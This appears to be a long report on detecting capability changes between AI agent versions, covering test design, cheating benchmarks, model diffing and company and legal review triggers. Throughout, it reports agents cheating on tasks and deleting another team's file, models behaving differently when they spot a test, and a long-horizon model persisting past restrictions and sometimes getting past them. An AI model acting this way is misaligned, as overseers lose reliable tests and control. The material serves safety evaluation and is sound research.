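In the paper, when the system wrote new tests after seeing the proposed edit, 24% of the repaired versions it accepted had lost some old ability, compared with 9% when the tests were fixed beforehand. This finding applies to any release test, so the shop should settle its cases and margin before anyone looks at how version 2 behaves.

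Rehan's TDAD method treats a written specification as the starting point. One coding agent turns it into tests, and another revises the agent's prompt until it passes those it is allowed to see. When the specification changes, the second coding agent starts from the old prompt and works towards the new tests. Rehan then calculates a spec-update score:

score = old behaviour tests that the new agent passes / all old behaviour tests

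These tests cover behaviour that the update was supposed to preserve, and the coding agent never sees them while revising the prompt. The average score was 97.2%, but this includes only the 7 of 12 attempts that produced a prompt that passed all the visible new tests.

The score measures lost behaviour, so it can miss new abilities. In one update, a customer support agent gained a tool for reporting abusive customers. Tests written for the old version could not have covered this tool, so an agent could score 100% and still have it. A few old tests do check for effects the agent shouldn't have, such as revealing private data. Averaging hides their results, because failing one privacy test among a hundred tests lowers the score no more than failing a test of wording. The shop should report tests of forbidden effects separately.

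TDAD also checks the tests themselves. A third coding agent writes deliberately faulty prompts, such as one that lets the support agent skip its identity check, and Rehan counts how many the tests catch. In the successful runs on updated agents, the tests caught every faulty prompt. The shop could do the same by planting a known widening in a copy of version 1, such as an instruction to copy in strangers. If its 400 cases miss the change, a clean result for version 2 is little evidence that it does no more than version 1.

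Comparing only the cases that both versions get right can hide new abilities entirely. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool for testing text classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. The tool makes small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding a space or a typing error, and compares how often each version's answer stays the same. Across three updates, it flagged 16 declines in behaviour, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one update, accuracy rose from 46% to 73%, but among texts that both versions had classified correctly, the share of answers that stayed the same after a space was added fell from 69% to 45%.

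Alteron measures lost robustness. It leaves out texts that the old version got wrong so that ordinary mistakes don't confuse the comparison, but a reviewer checking whether the new version does more needs those cases most. The idea of making harmless changes to the text is still worth borrowing. If a spelling mistake in a ticket changes who receives the agent's reply, the shop has found a problem without deciding what the perfect reply would be.

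### One set of scenarios for many models

An operator who can't afford a large test may find a similar one that somebody else has run. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the results of 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over the same 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

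This benchmark comes closer than the quality scores above to testing what a system can do, because it counts unwanted actions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent evidently had the power to delete the file, and the benchmark measures how readily models misuse that kind of power.

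Operators can also use the rates to judge a change of model. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, so that upgrade probably reduces cheating. But the interval around the newer model's score runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and operators shouldn't base decisions on gaps as small as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%. An average can also fall while one kind of cheating becomes more common, which operators can check for in the results Gray Swan publishes for each environment.

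A rate doesn't measure how much damage each event does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow with a model's abilities even if the model cheats no more often. A public score also can't replace the shop's own test, because Gray Swan's scenarios don't use the shop's prompts, tools or permissions.

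### Errors in grading

A program can check each run for simple violations, such as an email sent to an address that isn't on the ticket. For questions of judgement, such as whether the agent misled a customer, most teams use a language model as the grader, because people can't read thousands of runs.

Graders' errors can outnumber the events the shop is looking for. In the study by Yi and colleagues, program checks had an error rate of 2.5% and language-model graders 7%. At 7%, 400 runs would produce 28 wrong grades, while the evidence about late refunds rested on 14 cases. Random errors tend to fall equally on both versions and make a real difference harder to see. Errors that favour one version are worse, since they can create a false difference or hide a real one. A newer model might explain its actions more persuasively and so receive more lenient grades.

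People can check the runs a grader flags, but they rarely check the ones it passes. In a study of models cheating in cybersecurity tests, AISI adjusted its automatic monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It warned that the monitor may still miss cases, so its figures are minimum estimates. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from past evaluations, and also said it may have missed others.

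A reviewer can allow for violations the grader misses. If the grader catches only 80% of them, then after 400 runs with no alarms, the highest plausible violation rate is about 0.94% instead of 0.75%. The shop can estimate the grader's catch rate by mixing in runs with known violations, from both versions, and counting how many it flags. For the refund agent, most of the important effects are payments and emails, so the shop can do much of the grading from server logs, without a language model.

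### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a poor guide to live behaviour if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently. A customer called "Test User", an order number that doesn't exist or a payment server that answers instantly could each reveal the test. Running both versions on the same cases doesn't solve this, because a new model that is better at spotting tests may break the rules less often than the old one in the test and more often with real customers.

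The shop can check for this by writing each case in two forms, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible, and comparing how the same model behaves. If the model breaks the refund policy more often in the realistic form, the artificial cases understate the risk. The best realistic cases are past tickets with the customers' details changed. Keeping the cases private also helps, because they may otherwise end up in a model's training data. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason.

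The shop can match real use even more closely by giving version 2 copies of live tickets while version 1 continues to answer the customers. It intercepts version 2's emails and payments, then compares the two versions' logs. This works well for the first reply. After that, the customer is responding to what version 1 wrote, so the shop can't see how a longer conversation with version 2 would have gone.

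## Searching for differences no test was written for

The shop's 400 late-refund cases can show that the new model breaks the refund policy more often, but not that it has started copying customers' relatives into replies, because nobody wrote a case for that. OpenAI's release tests missed ChatGPT's flattery for the same reason. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests, only as a hypothetical, that model diffing might have caught the flattery.

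Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models without deciding beforehand what to look for. Some methods compare the text the models write, so anyone who can send prompts to both models can use them. Others compare the numbers inside the models as they process text, which requires a copy of each model's weights. Both kinds of method produce a list of possible differences that somebody has to check and sort.

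### Comparing what the models write

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method that uses only the models' answers:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, another language model lists the differences between the two answers, such as "Model A is more verbose".
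3. A program groups similar remarks. It hides the models' names first, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same group.
4. A language model sums up each group as a single hypothesis, such as "gives short answers".
5. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the remarks named. It drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
6. A judge, also a language model, checks each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts. It sees the two answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis is about, and picks one answer or "neither".

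The fresh prompts are needed because anyone who searches 1,000 pairs of answers for patterns will find some that are accidents. From the judge's decisions, Kempf and colleagues calculate two measures:

frequency = pairs in which the judge sees the behaviour / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which it picks the predicted model / pairs in which it sees the behaviour

Earlier work used a measure much like frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can give a low score to the finding a reviewer most needs. In one test, Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gives harmful advice had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency, so it scored 0.034. The hypothesis that the copy gives shorter answers scored 0.73.

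Kempf and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method based on internal features, which are patterns inside a neural network that correspond to recognisable concepts. The two methods produced hypotheses that were about equally accurate, frequent and interesting, with interest rated by other language models. The simple method gave more general descriptions. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its description was that one version used tables to organise information, while the feature method's was that there were more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, since tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

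However, the features in this comparison came from a third model that read the answers. The result is a good reason to try the simple method first, but it doesn't show whether examining the internals of the two compared models would reveal more.

Neither method detected that a specially trained copy of Google's Gemma model assumed its users were women. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the models much opportunity to show such an assumption, and even on those, fewer than 7% of either model's answers showed it. The shop should therefore use its own past tickets instead of general conversations.

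*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds stricter statistics. A language model reads pairs of answers to related prompts, typically 20, and proposes one difference between the two models. A judge then scores answers to other prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The hypothesis is kept only if the scores separate the models better than chance would, after a correction that limits false findings to an expected 5% of the hypotheses kept. In each of four runs, the method found all 36 personalities that the researchers had planted. It costs about $0.09 per hypothesis, or about $18 for 200.

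It also found that editing ten facts in a Llama model had side effects. The model often drifted into talk of Albania and the Soviet Union, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test, which compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", showed almost no change.

For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 hypotheses survived testing on prompts about personality and values. About 10 of 50 survived on sentence-completion prompts about people and other subjects. The method didn't report differences where it found no evidence, but a reviewer who had used only the first set of prompts would have missed the damage.

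### Letting an agent choose the prompts

Testers who use a fixed set of prompts can't follow up when an answer hints at a difference between models. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes "diffing agents" that write their own prompts. Each run starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday. The agent then has ten turns to question the two models being compared, and can ask each for up to five answers at a time. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that contradict its own hypothesis, and to report "no difference found" if the evidence is weak.

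For each pair of Gemini models, 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings, from which another model chose the three most interesting. Some were only habits, such as Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". Others could affect what a system does. Gemini 3 Flash met exact word and character limits every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor always refused. The team spot-checked its findings and thought they were correct, but didn't report how many it checked.

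The team measured false findings by giving the agent two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. The instructions set a 5% threshold for rejecting the assumption that the models are identical. Even if the agent followed this threshold perfectly, 50 runs on identical models would produce two or three false findings on average. The team expects that having a separate agent do the checking would reduce false findings.

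The team also planted differences, such as a model that replied in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent found the French and put the limit at about 175 characters, which is close to 30 words. It was generally better at identifying a changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In another test, a model changed how it indented Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent noticed the indentation but not the link to animals. This is a weakness for release reviews, because reviewers who don't know what triggers a behaviour can't write test cases that reliably produce it.

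Comparing two models helped on subtle planted changes, where the diffing agent almost always did better than an agent that could prompt only the new model. But even the diffing agent, which could choose its own prompts, missed the Gemma model's assumption about its users.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to apologies and another to questions about cooking.

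Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can build one dictionary for two models. For a text x, it learns

old model's activations ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) aⱼ

new model's activations ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) bⱼ

Here fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j, which is the same for both models. The patterns aⱼ and bⱼ are what that feature contributes to the old and new models' activations. If aⱼ is close to zero and bⱼ is not, the feature seems to exist only in the new model, so a reviewer would look at it first.

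Many of these apparent differences are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Gemma model before and after its training as a chatbot. A standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as existing only in the chatbot, but most of them were present in both models.

The errors come from a penalty that keeps the crosscoder from using too many features at once. For each feature, the penalty is

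fⱼ(x) × (|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|)

where |aⱼ| and |bⱼ| are the sizes of the two patterns. If a feature is weak in the old model, the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking aⱼ to zero, which makes the feature look new. The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. One shared feature costs f|a| + f|b|, and a pair of separate features, one for each model, costs exactly the same. The crosscoder may therefore split one shared concept into an "old" feature and a "new" one.

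Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Shrinking a pattern then has no benefit, and a duplicate takes up a place that another feature could use. Both errors became much rarer.

A crosscoder can also miss real differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature helps to describe both models, so training favours it over a feature of only one. Because the dictionary has limited space, several real differences may be combined into one confusing feature. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders do badly when extra training has changed only one narrow behaviour. Their version also learns to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations, and it found the relevant features in ten deliberately altered models.

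A simpler option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on only the difference between the two models' activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* tests this by adding each method's approximation of the difference to the original Gemma model's activations, then running the result through the chatbot's remaining layers. The crosscoder's approximation closed 60% of the gap to the chatbot's own output, and the simpler method's closed 88%. Those figures come from one pair of small models, so they may not hold for large ones.

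### Comparing models with different designs

Earlier published work with crosscoders compared a model with a further-trained copy of itself. But a new release may have a different internal design, with activation lists of a different length and another way of dividing text into tokens. One model might treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore match the same stretches of text in both models and compare the activations at the end of each stretch.

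They also divide the dictionary's 131,072 features so that 6,554 can describe only the first model, another 6,554 only the second, and the rest are shared. Training usually favours features that describe both models, but it cannot do so in the reserved sections. In tests with artificial data, this method found more of the true differences but usually also produced more false ones.

The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for the belief that America is superior. They had expected political differences like these, but not the feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

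The researchers tested these features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Party feature made it write propaganda, while weakening the feature produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts for each political feature, steering strongly affected the model the feature came from and barely affected the other. This is good evidence that the features influence behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

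Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, but it still couldn't recite them reliably and mostly made them up. Finding a feature in only one model therefore doesn't prove that the model has a new ability. Jiralerspong and Bricken also note that Llama may have the concept of agreement with the Party but represent it differently.

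### Using these methods for a release check

| | Comparing answers | Comparing internals |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The ability to send prompts to both models | Both models' weights |
| Cost | About $0.09 per hypothesis for Pope and colleagues | About 96 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips, plus 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1, for Jiralerspong and Bricken |
| Candidates to sort | Dozens or hundreds | 6,554 reserved features for each model |
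| What it can miss | Behaviour that the prompts don't bring out | Differences that the dictionary leaves out or that nobody examines |

An operator who rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can't get its weights, so the refund shop has to compare the old and new models' answers. It should collect the old model's answers before the maker retires that model. This comparison is also useful after an alarm about an unannounced model change.

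Comparing internals makes more sense for the companies that build models, and for operators of models with downloadable weights, but even they need a way to sort the candidate features. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features in the reserved sections didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They had a language model describe each feature, kept those that sounded concerning, and tested these by steering. A harmful feature with a dull or mistaken description would be dropped before testing. The results also varied across three training runs with the same settings. The Party feature appeared in all three, but the American one appeared in only two.

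Rare behaviour is difficult to find with any of these methods. If a new behaviour occurs in one answer in 1,000, Kempf and colleagues' method would see it about once, which isn't enough to form a group. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* offers a way to make such behaviour more common in tests. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the method exaggerates the change in those scores:

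amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the new model gives a token a probability of 1 in 1,000, up from 1 in 10,000 in the old model, and the other tokens' probabilities have hardly changed. With α = 1, the token's probability in the amplified version is about 1 in 100. The tester still has to check that the new model itself can produce whatever turns up, because nobody plans to release the amplified version. The method also needs token scores from both models, which many services don't provide.

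None of these methods can show that a list of differences is complete. Kempf and colleagues say the methods they compared haven't been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on their own. A search that finds nothing shouldn't replace any of the shop's existing tests or limits.

### From a finding to a permanent test

Most findings will be about style. In the three comparisons by Kempf and colleagues, interest ratings averaged between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5. If the new refund agent apologises more often and uses bullet points but pays the same refunds, opens the same files and writes to the same people, its reach hasn't changed. Tone can still matter, as ChatGPT's flattery did, but tone problems belong in a quality review.

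The reviewer should therefore compare what the two versions do as well as what they write. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares a coding agent on 731 matched tasks before and after extra training. The agent ran a formal software test in 37.5% of runs before the training and 73.3% after it. This is a change in the agent's actions, because running a test executes code on the machine. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a language-model judge that compares two agents' complete runs on one aspect at a time, such as tool use. The judge scores only the gap between the agents, so they tie if both make the same mistake. That would be a flaw in a general safety test, but a reviewer looking for widened capabilities needs only the differences.

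A single finding can combine a change in tone with a change in action. The diffing agent's report on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered both its longer explanations for refusals and its greater willingness to comply, but only the greater willingness could lead to a new effect. Pope and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can pass their checks even if part of it is inaccurate. The reviewer should split such a finding into separate claims and check each one.

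Suppose a search suggests that the refund shop's new model is "more considerate towards customers' families". The logs show that it sometimes uses the "cc" argument to copy in a relative whose email address appears in the ticket, although the customer didn't ask it to. The shop can turn this into a test:

1. It defines the event as something a program can check, such as an email to anyone other than the customer on the ticket.
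2. It writes new tickets that mention a relative's address without asking for a copy, along with similar tickets that contain no such address. The tickets that suggested the idea would exaggerate the effect.
3. It runs both versions on enough matched tickets to detect the smallest increase it cares about.
4. If the difference is real, it adds the tickets to its regular tests and stores both versions' results with the baseline.

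The shop should keep the test even if it then limits "cc" to its own domain, because blocked attempts to write to a relative would still appear in the log.

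## What triggers a new review at AI companies and in law

Few organisations run every test and comparison for every change. Most have a rule, or trigger, that determines which changes need a review. A new tool or a looser approval setting can reach users without a review if the trigger covers only new models.

The largest AI companies publish their triggers for a new review in safety frameworks, which mainly cover catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Most of these triggers, like those in California law, depend on the model. Some European rules also cover the tools and safeguards around the model, and US rules for medical devices let a regulator approve a range of changes in advance.

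### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The main review under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. This schedule is usually what triggers a new report, and version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, states that the reports "will not be published with each new model release".

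Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose catastrophic risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose much greater risks than any model it has analysed, from automated AI research or from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

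The first trigger depends on capability, so giving a public model a new tool would not by itself require an extra analysis. The second depends on risk, so access could matter. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a sabotage threshold for AI systems with "extensive access to sensitive assets", among other things. Giving an internal model much wider access could therefore require an analysis if Anthropic judged that it raised the risk enough.

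Anthropic's rule for changes to safeguards is looser. The company has to keep its practices in line with its last Risk Report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. If Anthropic relaxed an approval default that a report had described, the public might not learn of it for months.

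Anthropic's policy sensibly counts small improvements cumulatively. If the company released five models, each slightly better than the last, and had analysed the risks of only the first, it would have to compare the fifth with the first rather than the fourth.

Older versions of Anthropic's policy had a numerical trigger. From October 2024, the company had to make a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. The present trigger depends more on judgement, which is hard to exercise and hard for outsiders to check. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that this kind of assessment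 was "more subjective than we would like".

### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a new risk assessment if its basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

- Further training materially changes the model's capabilities.
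- The model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk.
- A serious incident occurs.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't promise to.

The second example means a new tool could trigger a review without a new model. The increase in risk would have to be very large, though, because the framework deals with harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An update that let an agent email a shop's payment records to strangers would fall far below that. The example also refers to OpenAI's own systems, so it doesn't clearly cover tools a customer adds.

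Smaller organisations could copy OpenAI's practice of recording, when it accepts a risk, the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The refund shop could write that its approval of version 1 depends on replies going only to the customer on the ticket. Anyone who later added a "cc" argument would know that the approval no longer applied.

OpenAI still bases its approach to severe risks on its separate Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers significant new features, which could include tools, if they make an existing safety report out of date. The framework may change, however. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

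OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. A released model stays at the same stage when it gains a tool or when an approval default changes, so neither would trigger a review under this rule.

OpenAI also wants some checks to happen before there is anything to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.)

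### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without added protections could help cause severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, explains that each level has an alert threshold just below it. A model that reaches this threshold may advance to the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before its next scheduled assessment.

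Google DeepMind aims to detect when a model reaches these levels "throughout the model lifecycle". Version 3.0 of the framework required an assessment for a model's first external release and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Rijo lists six changes in version 3.1, none of which removes this trigger.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come from the same original training run. A new snapshot could therefore have had a lot of further training without counting as a new model. Google would have to reassess it only if it judged the new capabilities meaningful. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework's reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

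The table applies the three companies' main triggers to changes that leave the model itself alone:

| Framework | New tool | Wider permissions | Looser approval default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No extra analysis for a public model | Possibly, for a model used internally | Usually reported later, if noteworthy |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes, if it materially increases a severe risk | On the same condition | Only if it undermines the basis for accepting a severe risk |
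| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Probably only if it adds meaningful capabilities | Probably not | Probably not |

### Why the companies focus on models

Focusing on the model makes sense for catastrophic risks. Testing a model with the best tools available sets an upper limit on what it could do, whatever a customer connects to it, so adding one of those tools later shouldn't produce any surprises. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached a critical level of cybersecurity ability because of what it could do "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's most serious risk tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons also assume that a model may have tools.

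The limit may be too low if someone later builds a better tool or scaffold. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

An AI company's tests also can't cover the data and accounts that each customer connects. No test at OpenAI or Anthropic could reveal that the refund agent can now read crm/payments/, because the shop made that change on its own computers. The companies' frameworks therefore leave it to the operator to detect this kind of widening.

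### "Substantially modified" models in California

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This may help explain why parts of those laws also focus on models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

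The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to describe how they decide when a modification is large enough, so in practice each company can set its own threshold. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law, but the framework does not define the phrase either. Its three examples apply to models covered by the EU Act.

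In California, a new tool, permission or approval default probably wouldn't trigger a new review, because it leaves the model unmodified. Further training could, but each company's own rule determines how much is enough.

### Two triggers in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

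Makers of the most capable models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the law. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must update its report on a model when its reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. The code's examples of what can cause this include giving the model access to more tools and materially changing how AI systems use it. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

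The code treats a new tool as a possible reason for review more clearly than the other AI rules discussed here. OpenAI's examples include integrations but don't name additional tools. Like the companies' frameworks, the code covers only large-scale risks, so most new tools would not require a new assessment.

The code also does not apply to the refund shop, which uses another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding a tool involves no training, so it does not meet that threshold.

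The rules for high-risk systems apply to the system as a whole. A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. The provider must then have the system reassessed.

Suppose a company sells an AI system that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. A later release lets the system reject applicants without a person's agreement. The model and its tools are the same, but the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so this change could count as a substantial modification. A new tool or data source could also count if it affected compliance. This trigger comes closest to comparing what two deployed systems can do, but it covers changes to compliance and purpose, not every new effect.

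These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. An agent that pays refunds for a shop would probably not be high-risk anyway.

### Approving changes in advance

A foreseen change is not a substantial modification, so a provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices.

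The maker of a medical device normally needs FDA permission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which improves when its maker retrains it. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

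Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of each planned modification.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, both of each modification alone and of all of them together.

For example, the maker of a program that finds signs of pneumonia on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The plan could allow the release only if the retrained program still found at least 95% of cases in a fixed test. It would not allow the maker to add a tool for diagnosing cancer, because changes made under the plan should generally keep the device within its original intended use.

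The shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent, using the comparisons it already has:

| Part | Change approved in advance | Result for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new snapshot that passes the fixed tests and stays within the agreed margins | Depends on the tests |
| Tool definitions | An edit that gives no argument new authority, if the behavioural tests also pass | "cc" adds recipients, so a person decides |
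| Permissions | An edit for which a solver proves that the agent gains no new access | The agent gains crm/payments/, so a person decides |
| Refund check | An edit for which a solver proves that no order newly escapes sign-off | Two €30 items escape it, so a person decides |

With a margin of half a percentage point for late refunds, the model in the earlier example would also go to a person for review, because it raised the late refund rate by 2.5 percentage points.

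This method is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a program that reads X-rays. The X-ray program has one main job that its maker can measure, while a new language model can affect everything the agent does. The FDA recommends that plans contain a limited number of specific modifications, and a plan to adopt any better model isn't very specific. The shop could reasonably approve narrow changes to permissions or code in advance and keep a person involved in every change of model.

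### What existing checks missed

A triggered review can still miss a problem. Three cases from OpenAI and Anthropic show how this happens, but not how often, because companies don't publish every failure.

The first was an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. The update had done well in offline tests, which use prepared examples rather than live conversations, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided the good results mattered more. It began restoring the old version on April 28.

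OpenAI had also expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced it. OpenAI reported no way in which the update widened what ChatGPT could do. The old version could already flatter people, but the new one did it much more often. OpenAI later promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, which would have given the testers' doubts more weight.

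Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 also affected behaviour without any reported widening:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| Limit on text between tool calls | April 16 | April 20 |

The first change was not quiet, because Anthropic told users about it inside the product. The second was an unintended fault, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff used different builds from its customers. The staff's everyday use was therefore a poor test of the public version.

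Anthropic later traced a 3% drop to the line limiting text, which was released on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. The timing could have made the new model seem to be the cause, but the drop also appeared on the older Opus 4.6.

InfoQ describes how a user, Stella Laurenzo, found evidence of a change in Claude Code by analysing 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The agent had moved away from researching a problem first and towards editing files straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms match closely. Claude Code could already edit files, so the change was in how it used its existing permissions.

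Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also releases changes more gradually if they might make the product less intelligent. This rule is far more sensitive than the one for Risk Reports, since a single new sentence can trigger tests. But Anthropic introduced the rule to protect quality, so the tests may not record the effects that would reveal a new ability.

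The third case did involve a widening. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it before giving some staff access, but in use the model took unwanted actions that the tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes got past it. Its greater persistence widened what it could do, even though nobody had granted it new permissions.

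In this case the new model did trigger a review, but the tests did not resemble the long tasks that staff gave the model. OpenAI had released the model only to a limited group and was monitoring it, so the company could pause access while it fixed the problems. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the work.

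Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replays could not recreate the original conditions exactly, so the model may not have attempted the same actions each time. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first few weeks after staff regained access, but access was still limited and monitoring was on during that time.

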